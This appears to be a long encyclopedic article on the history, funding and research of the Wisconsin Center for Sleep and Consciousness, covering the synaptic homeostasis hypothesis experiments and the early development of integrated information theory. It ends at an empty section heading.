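# History and research programme of the Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness

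## How the centre was founded, organised and funded

The Center for Sleep and Consciousness is a research group in the Department of Psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its directors are Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, Italian physicians and neuroscientists who came to Madison in 2001. They study why brains need sleep and what makes a physical system conscious. Their work on sleep led to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, that sleep weakens the connections between neurons that waking has strengthened, and their work on consciousness led to integrated information theory (IIT), an account of what consciousness is and how much of it a system has. The two subjects overlap because a healthy person loses consciousness for parts of every night and regains it without any drug or injury.

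A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and it grows stronger or weaker with experience. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The Madison researchers use a high-density version, a cap with up to 256 electrodes, so they can see where a wave starts and which way it travels.

The two main kinds of sleep are non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) and rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. NREM sleep takes up most of the night and includes deep sleep. In REM sleep, the eyes dart about under closed lids, the EEG looks much more like that of a waking person, and dreams are most common. Slow waves are large EEG waves in NREM sleep that arise when many neurons fall silent and fire again roughly in step. Jenny Price likened them to a stadium crowd shouting in unison, and weaker waves to the buzz of a full restaurant,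 in *Bedtime Story*, a 2009 article for the university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*. Slow waves matter to the group because they track the need for sleep. Huber, Esser and colleagues wrote in *TMS-Induced Cortical Potentiation during Wakefulness Locally Increases Slow Wave Activity during Sleep* (2007) that slow-wave activity increases in proportion to the time spent awake and decreases during sleep.

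### From Pisa to Madison

Tononi and Cirelli met in 1984 at the University of Pisa's medical school, when he was a psychiatry resident and she was a medical student working in his sleep laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Medical Alumni Association's *Sleep Researchers Walking Conversations Help Foster Research Breakthroughs* (2017). But Tononi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists his medical degree in 1985 and his residency from 1985 to 1989, so either the year of the meeting or his rank at the time is slightly off.

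Pisa already had a name in the field. Giuseppe Moruzzi, a major figure in sleep research, had used EEG there to study the sleeping and waking brain. Tononi took a doctorate in neuroscience alongside his residency, for work on how the brain regulates sleep, and fitted in a sleep-research fellowship in Lyon and a spell as an army medical officer. Cirelli took both her medical degree and her doctorate at Pisa. She began there, as she recounts on Cirelli-Tononi Lab's *Chiara Cirelli*, to look for the molecules that change between sleep and waking, and to study the part that the noradrenaline system plays in regulating sleep. (Noradrenaline is a signalling chemical that the brain releases in waking and much less in sleep.)

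In 1990 Tononi left for the Neurosciences Institute, first in New York and from 1993 in San Diego, where he worked mostly on theory. He wrote *A Universe of Consciousness* (2000) there with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Cirelli kept the sleep experiments going in Pisa, then moved to San Diego as a fellow in experimental neuroscience so that the two could continue working together. The later centre similarly combines the theory of consciousness, which dates from Tononi's years at the institute, with the sleep experiments, which he and Cirelli had started in Italy and which continued throughout.

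Ruth Benca brought Tononi and Cirelli to Wisconsin. Benca, then a professor of psychiatry there and a sleep researcher, knew Cirelli from scientific meetings and invited her to have a look at Madison. Cirelli told the alumni association that neither of them was really on the job market, but they said yes. Tononi became professor of psychiatry in 2001. Cirelli dates her professorship in the department to the same year, although Price listed her as an associate professor in 2009.

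Other universities have regularly tried to hire the pair. Cirelli's reasons for staying include a supportive university, "lots of space" and the chance to "be left alone". The two live in a log house in the woods southwest of the city and plan experiments on a daily hour-long walk. They pass fallen oaks whose roots Cirelli has painted bright blue to represent synapses.

### Three bodies with similar names

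The laboratory began in 2001 and seems to have operated for some years before it was called a centre. In the 2007 paper by Huber and colleagues, the Wisconsin researchers gave only the Department of Psychiatry as their address. The centre has no founding date on public record. An early dated use of its name comes from November 2014, when Sleep Review's *UW Sleep Scientists Win $7.7 Million Grant* reported a large federal grant and introduced Tononi and Cirelli as directors of the Center for Sleep and Consciousness. UW–Madison's neuroscience training programme posted the same news on 5 November under the heading *Congratulations to Dr. Giulio Tononi & Chiara Cirelli* (2014). The name may well be older, and "the centre" is probably best understood as a name that the laboratory adopted later.

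Benca directed a different centre, the University of Wisconsin Center for Sleep Medicine and Sleep Research, which Price described as "newly established" in the spring of 2009. Tononi was a member. It was based at the Wisconsin Sleep clinic on the west side of Madison, where most of the bedrooms were for patients with sleep apnoea, body clocks that kept them up at night, or insomnia too complicated for a family doctor. Research volunteers also slept there, under an infrared camera, and trainee doctors from psychiatry, neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics could do rotations. By 2017 Benca had left to chair a psychiatry department at the University of California, Irvine.

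The Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness (WISC) is the newest of the three. Its *Overview* says it was founded in 2017 and describes a clinical sleep programme with a research group attached. Tononi's CV has him directing it from 2016, but the institute's news archive first calls him director in April 2017. Perhaps the university appointed him before the institute opened, or perhaps one of the two dates is imprecise. The institute's *Mission* lists duties ranging from patient care and the training of clinicians to new recording technology and public policy on sleep deprivation. These are close to what Benca's centre did, with consciousness added, so the institute looks like a successor, though its *Overview* does not mention her centre.

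Even the university mixes up the names. The alumni association's 2017 article places the pair's experiments at the institute, then describes their "joint lab" as part of the HealthEmotions Research Institute, another unit of the psychiatry department. The university's news site files stories under the tag "Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness", which is not the name of any actual body, and one of those stories is about the institute. By 2018 researchers from the group were putting the institute's name on their papers, including *Human Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Shows Local Increases in Low-Frequency Oscillations* (Baird, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2018). In March 2026 the Center for Sleep and Consciousness announced on its news page that work on brain stimulation had taken place "at CSC/WISC". The centre and the institute share a street address and a telephone number.

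In July 2026 the group's website was still headed Center for Sleep and Consciousness. On 10 September a version at a new web address, with the same menus, was headed Cirelli-Tononi Lab. This seems more likely to be a change of heading than a reorganisation. No announcement of a formal renaming has been found, and the new version kept the old contact address, which begins with "csc". At the start of September, Tononi's departmental profile, UW–Madison's *Giulio Tononi*, still had separate entries for the institute and the Center for Sleep and Consciousness.

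### Who leads what

Tononi directs the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness and is also its director of research, according to the institute's *Giulio Tononi*. He and Cirelli co-direct the centre. His work covers the theory of consciousness, brain recordings in sleeping volunteers and in patients, and computer models of the brain; the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Giulio Tononi* gives the full list. Cirelli runs the molecular and genetic work, mostly in fruit flies, mice and rats. Her laboratory has catalogued hundreds of genes whose activity differs between sleep and waking, screened thousands of lines of mutant flies for unusual sleep, and measured synapses under the electron microscope. The division is loose, and they have published a great many papers together. In 2017 the joint laboratory had more than 20 researchers, from ten countries outside the United States.

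Melanie Boly, a neurologist with a joint appointment in psychiatry, is also a principal investigator. She spends three-quarters of her time on research and the rest treating people with epilepsy, according to the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Melanie Boly*. She uses IIT to study the loss of consciousness in states such as coma, anaesthesia and seizures. Before and during her time at Wisconsin, she trained with several leading researchers who study unresponsive patients, including Steven Laureys and Marcello Massimini.

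Larissa Albantakis has been one of the main developers of the theory's mathematics. The centre listed her as an associate scientist in 2019 and as a professor by June 2025. She now has her own laboratory in the psychiatry department, the 4C Computational Psychiatry Lab, which is funded separately. Its *Support* page lists a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant for a project on causation and free will, and a private fund from Jack and Pat Lane for schizophrenia research.

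The institute has a wider membership than the centre. The Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness' *Affiliated Researchers and Clinicians* lists Tononi, David Plante, Stephanie Jones, Brady Riedner and Anne LeGare. Plante won a 2020 award from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Foundation for research on hypersomnia, or excessive sleepiness. Jones and Riedner were assistant directors in 2019, according to the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Press*, and spoke to reporters that summer about a Philips headband designed to boost slow waves. The institute's news page also covers Rama Maganti, an epilepsy specialist in the neurology department, who won a Defense Department grant in 2023 to study traumatic brain injury. Grants like Maganti's went to the institute's wider membership and did not pay for the centre's research.

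### Who paid for the work

The sleep research has relied mainly on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The academic database Neurotree lists Tononi's NIH grants from 2001 to 2019, nearly all of which concern sleep. The first, for 2001 to 2004, funded a search for changes in the brains of rats that stay awake too long. The group had already screened about 10,000 genes and found that the activity of most did not change. The grant was meant to fund further study of one exception, the gene for an enzyme that inactivates noradrenaline.

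Searches of this kind are hard to finance. Cirelli told Price that reviewers think of them as "fishing expeditions", meaning that the applicant has no idea what will turn up. This made the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which was set up for unconventional proposals, valuable to the group. In 2005 NIH gave Tononi $2.5 million over five years to test the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis by several methods at once. The grant database Grantome lists a total cost of $710,404 for fiscal 2006, well above the award's average of $500,000 a year, probably because the $2.5 million leaves out the overheads that NIH pays to the university.

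The next large grant came from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH. Tononi applied for four years of funding to set up a Conte Center, NIMH's name for a collaborative neuroscience programme, and received it under an NIH category for planning and feasibility studies. Grantome lists the grant as running from September 2007 to June 2012. Four projects tested the same hypothesis at different scales. Cirelli looked for stronger synapses in animals after time awake. Tononi had volunteers learn a task, then looked for a trace of the learning in the EEG over the brain area involved. Marcus Raichle at Washington University used brain scanners to study the same tasks, and Benca ran them in patients with major depression, some of whom feel better after a night without sleep.

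In 2014 the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), another part of NIH, began funding a programme called "Do Single Neurons Need to Sleep and Why?" It studied local sleep, in which one patch of the brain behaves as if asleep while the rest is awake, through separate projects on flies, mice and people. M. Felice Ghilardi, of the City College of New York, led one of the three. Sleep Review reported funding of $1.6 million for the first year and a planned ("recommended") total of $7.7 million over five years. Cirelli also has an NIH grant on the subject, *Local sleep and mental fatigue*, which runs until November 2028.

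NIH has funded consciousness research less often, and in a medical setting. From 2016 to 2019, Tononi and his Wisconsin colleague Matthew Banks had a grant to study how anaesthetics make animals unconscious. Their starting hypothesis, taken directly from IIT, was that anaesthetics work by breaking down the integration of information between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

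Most of the other identifiable money for consciousness research came from other sources. By 2017, Tononi had support for this research from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and he and Albantakis had support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to the Wisconsin Medical Alumni Association. Templeton later made equal grants to two colleagues, Cirelli for *Investigating the contribution of different cortical areas and layers to consciousness* and Boly for *Identifying the neural mechanisms of loss of consciousness during sleep*, which uses electrodes inside the human brain. The foundation also sponsors adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree on tests in advance. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, a private foundation in California, also supports Tononi's consciousness research.

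Two recent awards are harder to classify. *UW–Madison to launch novel research on suicide prevention and well-being* (Harris, 2023) announced a DARPA contract of up to $14 million over 30 months for the institute and the university's Center for Healthy Minds, which studies meditation. Volunteers would train with a meditation app by day for four weeks and receive weak electrical stimulation while they slept. The technique, temporal interference, combines high-frequency electric fields to stimulate a chosen spot deep in the brain. Researchers hoped that the stimulation would reinforce the training and that the combination would eventually help prevent suicide.

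Richard Davidson, founder of the Center for Healthy Minds, told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that a DARPA officer had approached him after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The agency wanted better-grounded military leaders as well as fewer suicides. In May 2025 the non-profit Corundum Convergence Institute (2025) gave Tononi a grant to try treating fatigue with the same kind of stimulation during naps. Both projects intervene in the brain during sleep, and neither directly tests the synaptic hypothesis or IIT.

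| Funder | Amount | Years | What it paid for | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Director's Pioneer Award | $2.5 million | 2005–2010 | Tests of the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis | Sleep |
| NIMH, Conte Center planning grant | $943,910 in fiscal 2010 (one year's figure) | 2007–2012 | Four linked projects on the same hypothesis | Sleep |
| NINDS programme grant | $7.7 million recommended | Five years from 2014 | Local sleep in flies, mice and people | Sleep |
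| NIH, to Cirelli | $555,340 in fiscal 2024 (one year's figure) | 2024–2028 | Local sleep and mental fatigue | Sleep |
| Corundum Convergence Institute | Not announced | From 2025 | Brain stimulation during naps | Sleep |
| DARPA, shared with the Center for Healthy Minds | Up to $14 million | 30 months from 2023 | Stimulation in sleep combined with meditation | Sleep and well-being |
| NIH, to Tononi and Banks | No figure | 2016–2019 | How anaesthetics cause unconsciousness | Consciousness |
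| DARPA, earlier support | No figure | By 2017 | Tononi's work on consciousness | Consciousness |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation, to Tononi with Albantakis | No figure | By 2017 | Tononi's work on consciousness | Consciousness |
| Templeton, to Cirelli | $230,000 | 2022–2024 | Which cortical areas and layers matter | Consciousness |
| Templeton, to Boly | $230,000 | 2023–2025 | Loss of consciousness in sleep | Consciousness |
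| Tiny Blue Dot Foundation | No figure | By 2020 | Tononi's consciousness research, and a fellowship | Consciousness |
| Named chairs | No figure | From 2006, 2008 and 2024 | Professorships for Tononi and Cirelli | Both |

The chairs are also split between consciousness and sleep. Tononi became Distinguished Professor of Consciousness Science in 2006 and took the David P. White Chair in Sleep Medicine in 2008, and Cirelli received a Chair in Sleep Research in September 2024. The sums in the table cannot be added to give a total budget, because some are ceilings, some cover a single year, and Harris's announcement does not divide the $14 million between the two groups that share it. Still, the published figures for sleep research are much larger than those for consciousness, and the sleep money came mostly through NIH, where panels of outside scientists score each application.

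The relationship with Tiny Blue Dot is closer than that. The foundation's profile of Tononi, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Giulio Tononi*, records that it funds his consciousness research and that he sits on its advisory board. Its chief scientist is Christof Koch (Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, *Tiny Blue Dot Summit 2024*), a neuroscientist who has written papers on IIT with Tononi. From 2020 the foundation also paid for a research fellow at the institute, the philosopher Garrett Mindt, and Mindt (2021) lists Tononi as adviser and Koch as co-adviser. Foundations often take advice from the scientists they support, and this one discloses the arrangement. But these ties make its grants weaker evidence of outside confidence in the theory than grants from an independent panel would be.

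## Experiments on why the brain needs sleep

The group spent much of its sleep funding testing the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis (SHY), which Tononi and Cirelli first published in 2003. A sleeping animal cannot look out for predators or find food, yet every carefully studied species sleeps, from fruit flies to humans. To Tononi and Cirelli, this suggests that sleep does something essential that a brain cannot do while it is busy with the outside world, which they think is to weaken synapses.

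### How weaker synapses could help

*Sleep and the Price of Plasticity* (Tononi and Cirelli, 2014) begins its argument with learning. Firing uses a lot of energy, so a neuron should fire rarely, ideally when its inputs arrive together more often than chance would explain. Such coincidences usually come from something real, such as an object that stays in view. An awake animal learns mostly by strengthening the synapses that carry these inputs.

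Stronger synapses use more energy and need more proteins and fats. They are also bigger, and *Sleep function and synaptic homeostasis* (2006), an early statement of the hypothesis, lists the space they take up in the brain's grey matter as one of the disadvantages. A neuron with too many strong inputs starts to fire in response to meaningless coincidences, which makes its signals less informative. A synapse already near its maximum strength can't strengthen much more, which limits learning.

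Tononi and Cirelli think that if the brain trimmed its synapses during the day, it would trim the wrong ones. They imagine someone who spends a day with a new acquaintance. By evening, the synapses that respond to the acquaintance's face and voice are strong, while those for old friends have had little use. Weakening the idle synapses would mean remembering the acquaintance and forgetting the friends. During sleep, when the senses are largely cut off, spontaneous activity runs through old memories as well as new ones. Synapses that are strongly involved in this activity keep most of their strength, and the rest lose more. Tononi and Cirelli call this process down-selection.

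As an invented example, suppose a neuron has 100 synapses, each with a strength of 1.0. During the day, the 10 that take part in learning rise to 1.5 and the other 90 to 1.1, so the total goes from 100 to 114. Overnight, the trained synapses fall to 1.45 and the others to 0.95, which brings the total back to 100. A trained synapse is now 1.53 times as strong as an untrained one, up from 1.36 at bedtime, so the memory stands out more even though every synapse has weakened overnight. If sleep had shrunk all 100 by the same proportion, the total would also have returned to 100, but the ratio would have stayed at 1.36.

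Slow waves arise in NREM sleep as neurons switch between firing (ON periods) and silence (OFF periods). The stronger the synapses between the neurons, the more closely they switch together, and the larger the slow waves. Tononi and Cirelli suspect that this switching weakens the synapses. If two connected neurons fire at the same instant, the signal from the first reaches the second just after it has fired, and a synapse whose signals arrive too late tends to weaken. Low levels of noradrenaline during sleep also promote weakening. In the group's computer model, the rate of weakening is proportional to how strongly and synchronously the neurons fire, so it slows as the synapses weaken and eventually stops. That would explain why slow waves are largest at the start of the night and then die away.

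The evidence that synapses are weaker after sleep is older and broader than the evidence that slow waves weaken them.

### Flies

Cirelli screened mutant fruit flies and found several lines that sleep much less than normal or withstand sleep loss, according to her University of Wisconsin-Madison page. In *Reduced sleep in Drosophila Shaker mutants* (2005), Cirelli, Bushey and colleagues described flies that slept about a third as much as ordinary flies and died younger. The short sleep was caused by a mutation in *Shaker*, a gene for a channel that lets potassium out of a neuron after it fires.

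A mutant like this shows that a single gene can change how much an animal sleeps. It is much weaker evidence about what sleep is for, because a faulty potassium channel affects how excitable neurons are both day and night, and the flies may have died early for reasons unrelated to sleep.

Later fly experiments bear on SHY more directly. The group counted spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's branches where it receives signals, on one large neuron in the visual system. Tononi and Cirelli report that the number of spines rose after twelve hours awake in an enriched environment and fell again only in flies that could sleep. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because the sleep-deprived flies kept their extra spines, so time alone did not remove them. But flies have no cerebral cortex, and Tononi and Cirelli leave open whether insects and mammals trim their synapses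 in the same way.

### Measuring synapses in rats, mice and people

Researchers cannot measure the strength of every synapse in a living brain, so they measure things that tend to go with it. One is the number of AMPA receptors, which neurons use to detect the signalling chemical glutamate. In 2008 Vyazovskiy and others in Madison found that rats had 30–40% more AMPA receptors containing a component named GluA1 after being awake than after sleeping. They also stimulated the cortex on one side of the brain and recorded the response on the other. The steepness of this response, a classic measure of synaptic strength, increased over about four hours awake and decreased over about four hours of sleep. The decrease accompanied the decline in slow waves.

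People show a similar pattern. Huber and colleagues reported in 2012 that the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse grew steeper over 18 hours awake and returned to its starting level after a night's sleep. In 2017, Diering and colleagues, who were outside the Madison group, found more AMPA receptors after time awake, according to *Ultrastructural effects of sleep and wake on the parallel fiber synapses*. Liu and colleagues, also outside the group, extended the receptor evidence to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in *PLoS Biology* in 2024.

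All of these measures of synaptic strength are indirect. Noradrenaline can quickly make a neuron more excitable, which steepens its response even if its synapses are unchanged. Weaker inhibition might have the same effect, and *Necessity of the sleep–wake cycle for synaptic homeostasis* describes a continuing dispute over whether waking strengthens excitatory synapses, weakens inhibitory ones or does both. Receptor counts avoid that problem, but a receptor can be present without working fully. Tononi and Cirelli acknowledge most of these limits. They base their case on several imperfect measures changing in the same direction.

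de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*, looked at the synapses directly. They compared three groups of four mice. One group had slept for most of the first seven hours of daylight. The researchers kept another awake through the same hours by giving the mice new objects to explore. The last group had been awake of its own accord for most of the first seven hours of darkness, when mice are normally active. Having both kinds of waking meant that neither the time of day nor the stress of staying up could easily explain the result.

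The team used an electron microscope to reconstruct small blocks of motor and sensory cortex in three dimensions. The analysis covered 6,920 synapses, traced by annotators who did not know which group each mouse belonged to. The area of contact between the two neurons at each synapse was 18.9% smaller after sleep than after natural waking and 17.5% smaller than after enforced waking, with little difference between the two waking groups.

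Most of the change was in the smaller 80% of synapses, which shrank in proportion to their size, while the largest 20% barely changed. This fits down-selection quite well if the large synapses hold well-established memories, but de Vivo and colleagues do not know how long a synapse stays in the large, stable group.

The microscope can image each brain only once, after the animal is dead, so de Vivo and colleagues compared different mice and never saw a particular synapse shrink. They therefore cannot say how much of the 18% difference came from growth during waking and how much from shrinkage during sleep. The thousands of synapses they measured came from only 12 mice.

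The Madison group's findings on the number of synapses also seem hard to reconcile. In 2011 the group imaged the same areas of living cortex twice and found that month-old mice gained spines while awake and lost them while asleep. In adult mice, the study found little spine turnover and no effect of sleep on it. The mice in the electron microscopy study were also about 30 days old, according to *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake*, but their synapses were no more densely packed after waking than after sleep. Repeated imaging of the same branches may detect small changes that a comparison between animals misses, or the layers of cortex may behave differently.

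The size of the effect depends on age and brain region. In the motor cortex of unweaned mouse pups, the contact area was 33.9% smaller after sleep than after extended waking. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* (Cirelli and Tononi, 2020) reports smaller synapses after sleep in the hippocampus as well, though the pattern there differs from the one in the cortex. The group has since examined the cerebellum and the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits and skilled movement. The striatum work, by Squarcio and others (2025), concerned learning.

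Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) came closer to observing down-selection directly. They attached a fluorescent tag to GluA1 and followed individual spines in living adult mice that were learning to run on a complex wheel. Receptors on the spines decreased overall during sleep after learning. Mice that slept straight after training did better in the next session than mice kept awake. *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions* (Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improvement correlated with the weakening of synapses that the task had not engaged. This matches the invented example, where trained synapses become relatively stronger because the others weaken more. But the decrease in receptors is a net figure, so some spines may have gained receptors while more lost them.

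### Slow waves after learning

If slow waves reflect synaptic strength, then learning that uses one part of the cortex should enlarge the slow waves there on the following night. Huber and others tested this in 2004 with a task that draws on the right parietal cortex. Volunteers moved a cursor to targets while a computer rotated the cursor's path, so they had to adjust their movements. While they slept afterwards, high-density EEG showed more slow-wave activity over the right parietal cortex. The people with the largest local increase improved most at the task after sleeping.

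Two years later the group tried the reverse. They immobilised volunteers' arms for a day, and the part of the cortex that controls the arm then responded less to stimulation and showed fewer or smaller slow waves in sleep. This result makes it unlikely that anything unusual done to a limb increases slow waves. But the results of both experiments would also follow if slow waves reflected how hard an area had worked rather than how strong its synapses had become. Tononi and Cirelli also note that some studies with slightly different methods found no local change.

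### Local sleep

The idea that part of the brain can sleep while the rest stays awake originated outside Madison. Dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Pigarev later described neurons in the cat's frontal cortex that often stopped responding to sights when the animal became less alert but still behaved as if awake, according to *Partial sleep in the context of augmentation of brain function*.

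In *Local sleep in awake rats* (2011), Vyazovskiy, Olcese and colleagues recorded the firing of cortical neurons in rats that had been awake for a long time. Small groups of neurons briefly went silent, as they do in NREM sleep, and slow waves appeared in the local recordings. Neurons in one area often went silent while those in another kept firing. The rats were moving about with their eyes open, and their overall EEG was still typical of wakefulness. These silences became more common the longer the rats stayed awake, and the rats got steadily worse at reaching for a sugar pellet.

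The single-neuron recordings are the strongest part of this work, because an OFF period is much more specific to sleep than a slow wave on the scalp. They suggest that tiredness can build up in particular circuits. The evidence linking OFF periods to clumsiness is weaker, since a rat that has been awake for hours is tired in many ways at once. The experiment also did not measure synapses.

The same thing is hard to see in people because OFF periods do not show up in recordings from outside the skull, as *Does the Mind Wander When the Brain Takes a Break?* points out. Most human studies look for large slow waves instead, but they differ in which frequencies they count. In 2017 Nir and others, including Tononi and Cirelli, used electrodes inside patients' brains and found that lapses in neurons' firing came just before lapses in attention. *Global and Regional Vigilance* (2026) cautions that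 researchers use "local sleep" for two phenomena that may have different mechanisms.

### Objections

Marcos Frank, a sleep researcher then at the University of Pennsylvania, published a well-known critique of the hypothesis in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (Frank, 2012). He called the hypothesis elegant and agreed that sleep has a role in the brain's plasticity. But he could not see which cellular mechanism was supposed to weaken synapses, or how it fitted with known forms of plasticity. He concluded that the mechanisms were "mysterious" and the functional significance unknown.

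Tononi and Cirelli (2012), in *Time to Be SHY?*, answered that the hypothesis is about the function of sleep and does not depend on any specific mechanism. This is reasonable, since biologists often establish what an organ does before they know how, and flies and mammals may well weaken their synapses in different ways. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its supporters can always replace a failed mechanism with another. SHY is still testable because it predicts that synapses will be stronger overall after waking and weaker overall after sleep. Tononi and Cirelli accept that some synapses may weaken in waking and others strengthen in sleep, so finding a few that strengthen in sleep would not refute the hypothesis, but finding a net increase would.

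In 2012, Chauvette and others reported that in cats whose heads were held still, the cortex responded more strongly to stimulation of a sensory pathway after sleep than before. As little as ten minutes of sleep was enough. Tononi and Cirelli replied that the cats had probably not fully woken up. Based on the recordings, they thought the cells were still in an abnormal electrical state just after sleep, which could enlarge the response without any change in the synapses. In their own experiments, the animals had slept for hours and were fully awake when tested. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on their reading of another group's recordings.

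Neuroscience News' *Sleep Suppresses Brain Rebalancing* summarises a different challenge, from Keith Hengen and others. They disturbed the firing of neurons in rats' visual cortex by depriving the rats of vision. Each neuron gradually returned to its own normal rate while the rats were awake and active, but sleep suppressed the recovery. If neurons can restore their balance during waking, the argument that a brain must go offline to do so seems weaker. The results conflict only partly with SHY, because these neurons were raising their activity after losing input, whereas SHY concerns the weakening of synapses after learning. SHY also holds that most strengthening happens during waking.

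### Switching slow waves on in awake mice

Most of the evidence so far compares sleeping animals with waking ones, but sleep changes many things besides slow waves. Driessen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of slow waves by producing them in awake mice. They used optogenetics, in which genetically altered neurons respond to light. They kept the mice awake for five hours with new objects. In the last half hour, they used pulses of light to repeatedly silence a patch of cortex on one side of the brain, imitating natural OFF periods. The mice stayed awake and kept moving.

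When the mice finally slept, slow waves were smaller in the treated patch than in the matching patch on the other side of the brain, as if the treated patch had already had some sleep. The difference faded within a few hours. It appeared in two kinds of mice, ten of one and nine of the other, in which the light silenced neurons through different mechanisms.

To test whether the patch had simply rested, the researchers quietened the same kind of patch in six other mice by a similar amount, but steadily instead of in an on-and-off rhythm. Later slow waves did not change significantly. Five mice received both treatments on separate occasions, and in all five the rhythmic treatment reduced later slow waves more. This counts against the idea that slow waves only reflect how hard an area has been working.

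The team also examined synapses in mice killed before they could sleep. Levels of GluA1 receptors were lower on the treated side, by about as much as after natural sleep. Finally, to test memory, the team let mice explore a box with one kind of floor and, a day later, a box in which half the floor was new. A mouse that remembers the old texture spends more time on the new one. Thirteen mice kept awake for an hour after the first visit did worse than nine allowed to sleep. Eight mice that were kept awake but received the light pulses did as well as those allowed to sleep.

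In *Making waves* (de Chassey 2026), Cirelli called this "direct evidence that these on and off patterns are what really matter". Adrien Peyrache of McGill University, who was not involved, agreed that the important result was that the pattern alone reduced the need for recovery sleep. The result is the best evidence so far for the part of SHY that concerns slow waves. It shows that an imposed rhythm can lower the markers of synaptic strength, but not that natural slow waves cause most of this reduction on an ordinary night. GluA1 is also an indirect measure of synaptic strength. Luis de Lecea of Stanford, who was also not involved, said it was unclear whether the method would work in other parts of the cortex, and Peyrache wondered whether treating one area could affect the whole brain's need for sleep.

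### Stimulating people in their sleep

Optogenetics requires genetic changes and implants, so the group is trying electrical stimulation in people. In temporal interference, two pairs of electrodes on the scalp deliver currents at slightly different high frequencies. Where the currents overlap, their combined strength rises and falls slowly, at a rate equal to the difference between the two frequencies. According to *Novel NIBS in psychiatry*, the method assumes that the original frequencies are too fast to drive neurons, so only the slow rise and fall in the overlap has an effect.

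In *Enhancement of sleep slow wave activity using transcranial electrical stimulation*, Schaeffer, Haber and colleagues (2026) combined currents of 15,000 and 15,001 cycles per second to produce one beat a second, about the rate of a slow wave. They targeted the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain where many slow waves begin. Twenty-one healthy adults received the beat during NREM sleep, in about ten three-minute blocks on each night of stimulation. Seven others received the high-frequency current with no beat. The volunteers were part of a larger trial that combined stimulation at night with meditation or sham meditation during the day.

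Slow-wave activity rose during the blocks and stayed higher for the three minutes after them. The increase appeared across the whole scalp, not only near the target. No one reported feeling the current, and it did not wake people more often. During stimulation, slow-wave activity was also higher in the 21 than in the seven.

Slow-wave activity did not change over the whole night, possibly because half an hour of stimulation is too little to make a difference over about seven hours of sleep. SHY also allows that extra slow waves early in the night reduce the need for them later. However, slow-wave activity was also unchanged in the first four hours, and the trial does not show which explanation is correct.

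The evidence for the short-term increase has several weaknesses. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and they began this interim analysis after noticing large effects in the data. Each block started only once NREM sleep was stable, and sleep tends to deepen from there on its own. Spreading ten blocks over the night reduces that problem, and the comparison group helps, but it had only seven people, and the researchers compared slow-wave levels during stimulation rather than how much they had risen. People whose response grew most between the first and last nights also reported the biggest gains in how rested they felt. That is encouraging, but it is only a correlation in 16 people. The analysis did not include a memory test or a measure of synaptic strength.

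Other researchers have aimed the technique at the thalamus. In the 2026 preprint *Resonance-driven enhancement of sleep spindles using thalamic temporal interference stimulation*, Navas-Zuloaga, Raufeisen and colleagues report that a beat of five cycles a second increased the number of sleep spindles, short bursts of faster waves that support memory. Their co-authors Esra Neufeld and Niels Kuster also worked on the Wisconsin trial, so the result is not fully independent support for the method. Wisconsin's own spindle study was due to start in June 2026 with up to 24 people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Location- and Frequency-Dependent Effects of Thalamic Temporal Interference Stimulation During Sleep*.

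The group's nap trial should be more informative about whether enhanced slow waves benefit people. According to Veeva's *Power Nap With TES-TI*, volunteers come in twice and nap under a high-density EEG cap, and the researchers will check whether the stimulation increases slow waves and reduces mental fatigue.

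## Integrated information theory and how the centre became its home

In 1994, while at the Neurosciences Institute, Tononi and others proposed a measure called neural complexity. Mayner (2023) writes in *Integrated Information Theory*, a doctoral dissertation from the Madison group, that the measure is high when the parts of a brain do different jobs but still share a lot of information.

Tononi and Edelman applied this idea to consciousness in "Consciousness and Complexity", a 1998 paper in *Science*. They argued that every experience is integrated, because a person has it as a whole, and differentiated, because it is one of a vast number that the person could have had. They therefore proposed that the neurons behind consciousness form a "dynamic core", a cluster whose activity has both properties. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that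 this hypothesis linked consciousness to a kind of brain activity but did not specify what would be enough to make something conscious.

Tononi took that further step in Madison in 2004, in the first full statement of IIT. The earlier measures were statistical and tracked how closely the activity of one part correlated with that of another, whereas IIT measures how intervening on one part affects another. For example, two clocks that keep the same time are perfectly correlated, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other.

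Three revisions followed. The 2008 version tied the measure to a system's state at a given moment, and a companion paper in 2009 described the quality of an experience as a geometrical shape. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented IIT 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, adding the requirement that an experience has definite borders and a definite timescale, and identifying the experience with the causal structure itself. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) introduced a new formula for how much difference a cause makes and an explicit account of how causes and effects overlap, though they still call the theory a work in progress.

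### From experience to a number

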